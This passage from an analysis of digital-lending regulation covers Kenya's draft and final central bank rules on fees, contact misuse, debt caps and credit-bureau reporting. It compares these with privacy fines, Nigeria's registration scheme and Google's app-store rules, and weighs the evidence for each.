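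The early-repayment rule may not cover the flat fees that many digital lenders charge, because it ends only "interest" for the unused period. A lender could argue that its fee is not interest and keep all of it when a borrower repays after three days. The central bank could close this gap by counting as interest any charge that depends on the length of the loan.

Other provisions deal with firms that lend out their licenses. A lender may not outsource lending decisions or the management of its loan portfolio, and it remains liable for its agents and contractors. Kudos's arrangement in India, where app firms did almost everything, would break these rules.

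Lenders must also tell the bank in advance which apps, bank accounts and M-Pesa payment numbers they will use. This could be one of the draft's most useful provisions, because an illegal lender can rename its app in a day but still needs a way to receive money. The bank could check the payment numbers in borrowers' complaints against its list and ask phone companies to investigate any that no lender had reported.

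### Contacts and debt collection

The draft bans accessing a borrower's contacts or other phone records "for purposes of sending them messages" when a payment is late. It separately bans unsolicited calls and messages to those contacts, and shaming borrowers by posting their details online.

India bans lending apps from reading contacts, while Kenya's draft rules mainly ban debt collectors from misusing them. The draft allows data collection that is reasonably necessary for assessing a loan, so a Kenyan lender could argue that it needs the contact list to score applicants. Once the list is on the lender's servers, the regulator has to catch collectors misusing it, and they often use private phones. An outright ban on reading contacts is easier to check, because anyone can download the app and see which permissions it requests.

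The draft also requires borrowers to give an alternative contact, either their own or another person's, in case they are unreachable. A borrower who lists someone else must tell that person. This is a reasonable way to find someone who has changed numbers, but another clause bars repayment demands to a guarantor "or any other person" unless the borrower is in default and that person has had 14 days' notice. A collector could read this as permission to demand money from a listed contact who never guaranteed the loan. The draft's other provisions suggest this is not what the bank intended, but clearer wording would rule out that reading.

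### Limits on what late borrowers owe

Once a loan becomes non-performing, the lender can recover the outstanding principal, interest up to that amount, and reasonable collection costs. Someone who owes Sh1,000 in principal at that point would pay at most Sh2,000 plus collection costs.

This limit stops old debts from growing indefinitely, but it does little about the cost of being slightly late. At 9% a month without compounding, interest would take more than 11 months to reach the limit. Kutchova's charges in Malawi stopped at 32.5% of the loan, so the limit would not have lowered them. Techweez's *How a Digital Lending Loophole Turned a KES 300K Loan* (2026) describes a case where the payment came to Sh500,000. Even that would fall within the limit if the full Sh300,000 was still owed when the loan became non-performing.

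Nor does the limit follow the borrower from one lender to another, so it offers little to someone who keeps refinancing.

The final rules appear to help borrowers who can pay only part of what they owe. Under the draft, a payment went first to interest, then to fees, and last to principal. Business Daily reports that the final rules reverse this order and that analysts find the rules unclear.

Suppose a borrower owes Sh1,000 in principal and Sh90 in interest, and pays Sh500:

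| | Draft order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Principal left | Sh590 | Sh500 |
| Interest left | Sh0 | Sh90 |
| Total left | Sh590 | Sh590 |
| Next month's interest, at 9% of principal | Sh53 | Sh45 |

She owes the same total on the day she pays, but her debt then grows more slowly, provided the lender does not charge interest on unpaid interest. This saves very little on a loan this small and more on a large loan that takes a year to clear. Lenders earn less as a result and may respond by charging more at the outset.

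### Small debts and credit bureaus

Lenders may not send a credit bureau negative information about a borrower over a debt of Sh1,000 or less. For larger debts, they must warn the borrower, usually 30 days in advance. The Sh1,000 threshold addresses the problem of people losing access to cheaper credit over a few hundred shillings.

The risk is that people stop repaying tiny loans. In June 2025, 83.1% of loans of up to Sh1,000 and 69.4% of those between Sh1,000 and Sh5,000 were non-performing, according to Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans*. The article's claim that eight in ten of the smallest borrowers failed to repay does not follow from these figures.

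A non-performing loan ratio is the share of a lender's outstanding loans that are bad at a given moment. Repaid loans leave the books within weeks, while unpaid ones can stay for years. If a lender makes 100 one-month loans every month, never recovers 10 of them, and keeps each bad loan on its books for two years, it will eventually have 100 current loans and 240 bad ones. Its ratio will be 71%, although only 10% of its loans default.

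The true default rate on these loans could still be high, as it was at the Hustler Fund. The central bank could show whether it is by publishing the share of each month's new loans still unpaid 90 days after the due date. It could also compare repayment of debts just above and just below Sh1,000 to see whether the threat of a bureau listing makes borrowers more likely to repay.

### What the new rules may cost

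The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) is little help in judging the costs and benefits of the draft rules. It predicts no additional regulatory cost and concludes that the rules "will not impact the Public". It also discusses the effect on banks that break the Banking Act, although the draft exempts banks. Much of this reasoning seems to come from a statement about a different set of rules.

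Business Daily reports that lenders face steep increases in compliance fees and a Sh1 million fine (about $7,700), which was not in the draft, for paying the annual fee late. If the fine also applies to registered lenders, it would equal at least 5% of the capital of any firm below the Sh20 million threshold. Some small lenders may close, and others may not register.

Under the amended law, the bank can already suspend or revoke a lender's license for failing to resolve complaints properly or imposing unjustifiable charges, according to the law firm Spencer West's guide, *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*. For a firm whose loans are worth hundreds of millions of shillings, the threat of losing its license should be a much stronger deterrent than a fine. But the threat works only if lenders believe the bank will carry it out, and publishing suspensions, with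 the reasons for them, would help convince them.

### Kenya's privacy fines

Kenya's data protection commissioner can punish a lender for misusing personal data whether or not the lender is licensed. In 2023 the commissioner fined Whitepath, a loan-app company, Sh5 million after people complained that it had taken contacts from borrowers' phones and sent those contacts unwanted messages. Later that year, the commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the KeCredit and Faircash apps, Sh2.975 million for using contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages and calls.

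These cases are valuable because a public authority investigated the conduct and made a finding, whereas much of the evidence from India consists of allegations. The authorities also recognized the borrower's contacts as victims, even though those contacts have no contract with the lender.

Kenya's data protection fines may be too small to deter a large lender. The Data Protection Act of 2019 limits them to Sh5 million or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. In August 2026, the average licensed lender had about Sh655 million in outstanding loans. If harassment helped such a lender recover another 1% of that money, it would gain about Sh6.6 million, more than the largest possible fine. Many lenders are much smaller than average, but the chance of escaping punishment also makes harassment more attractive.

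Applicants for a lending license already need a data protection certificate, and the draft requires lenders to comply with the data protection commissioner's rules. The central bank could therefore treat a serious privacy breach as grounds for suspending a license.

To find out whether a fine stopped the harassment, the commissioner could wait six months after the fine and then ask a random sample of the lender's late borrowers whether anyone had called their relatives. Repeating the survey at lenders that had not been fined would help show whether the fine also changed competitors' behavior.

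### Nigeria's registration scheme

In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) took the lead in regulating loan apps. It raided lenders' offices in Lagos with other agencies in March 2022 and introduced an interim registration scheme that August. A consumer regulator can act on harassment without first settling which financial license a lender needs, but it is less able to judge whether the lender is financially sound.

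Once Google began to require registration, a lender that didn't register with the commission could lose its place in the app store, where it found many of its customers. The commission could also ask Google to remove a particular app, without having to find the people who ran it.

The FCCPC replaced the interim scheme with full regulations that took effect on July 21, 2025. They allow fines of up to ₦100 million (about $65,000 at the time) or 1% of turnover, and the commission can bar a company's directors for up to five years. The bar on directors may matter more than the fine, since an operator can abandon a company and start another under a new name. The regulations also ban loans that customers have not asked for. Existing lenders had until early January 2026 to comply.

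In 2026, Nigeria has a permanent scheme with stronger penalties, but it has had less than a year to work since that deadline. Counts of registered lenders and removed apps show that the commission has been active, but they don't measure how many borrowers still face threats, because a removed app may return under another name and a registered lender may keep its old collectors.

### Google's rules for loan apps

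Google can change what loan apps do in many countries at once. Its store is the main source of Android apps in most of them, and the company can refuse an update or remove an app without going to court.

| Start date | Rule in Google's store | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No loans that borrowers must repay in full within 60 days | An app can advertise a longer term than it really offers |
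| 2019 | Tight limits on reading text messages and call logs | Google allows some exceptions |
| January 31, 2023 | Loan apps in Kenya and Nigeria must show proof of a license or approval | An operator can borrow or fake a link to an approved firm |
| May 31, 2023 | Loan apps may not read contacts, photos, videos or precise location | Apps from outside the store, and data that operators already hold |

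Most loans from Kenya's licensed digital lenders last between a week and two months, so strict enforcement of the 60-day rule would remove many products that the central bank allows. Because many licensed lenders have reason to work around the rule, it also gives borrowers little help in spotting dishonest lenders.

The ban on reading contacts is more promising, because a lender that never collects a borrower's contacts can't use them to shame her if she falls behind. The ban does not cover text messages, and scoring firms in Nairobi were still reading M-Pesa receipts in 2025. Texts are useful for scoring, but they can also reveal whom a borrower pays regularly, which would help a collector identify her relatives or employer.

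Operators can also avoid Google's app store by using another store or sending borrowers a link to install the app directly. Removing an app from Google's store still makes it harder to reach new customers, but the borrowers who look elsewhere may be the most desperate.

Tests of the apps suggest that the rules have only partly worked. The 37 apps that Akanji and colleagues found sending sensitive data to their operators came from a sample collected in July 2025, two years after Google's ban on reading contacts took effect. This is strong evidence that violations continued, but it does not show how much worse things were before the ban.

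Researchers could measure the change by comparing versions of the same apps before and after May 31, 2023. Every Android app contains a list of the permissions it may request, so archived copies would show which lenders stopped requesting access to contacts and when. Comparing these apps with ones distributed outside Google's store would help separate the effect of Google's ban from that of new national laws.

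### Which tool has the best evidence

The evidence on app-store rules is the strongest, because outsiders can test an app without relying on a regulator or lender. It also includes the closest thing to a before-and-after study of lending. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Google's 2019 restrictions in India had a downside for borrowers, so a ban can protect privacy and still make credit harder to get. There is better evidence on what data apps collect than on whether the rules reduce harassment.

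Kenya's licensing ranks next for strength of evidence. The central bank's counts of licenses and loans are good evidence that lending continued to grow under supervision, but they do not measure how lenders treat people. The 2026 rules are too new to have results. The evidence for Nigeria's scheme is weaker than Kenya's because registrations and removals show even less about what happened to borrowers.

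The evidence of a wider effect is weaker for privacy fines than for licensing or app-store rules. The Kenyan cases document abuse well, but two penalties cannot show whether the rest of the industry changed. The evidence may be weak more because regulators rarely measure the results of their work than because fines are ineffective. A yearly survey of borrowers and the people in their phone contacts would allow a fairer comparison of the three tools.
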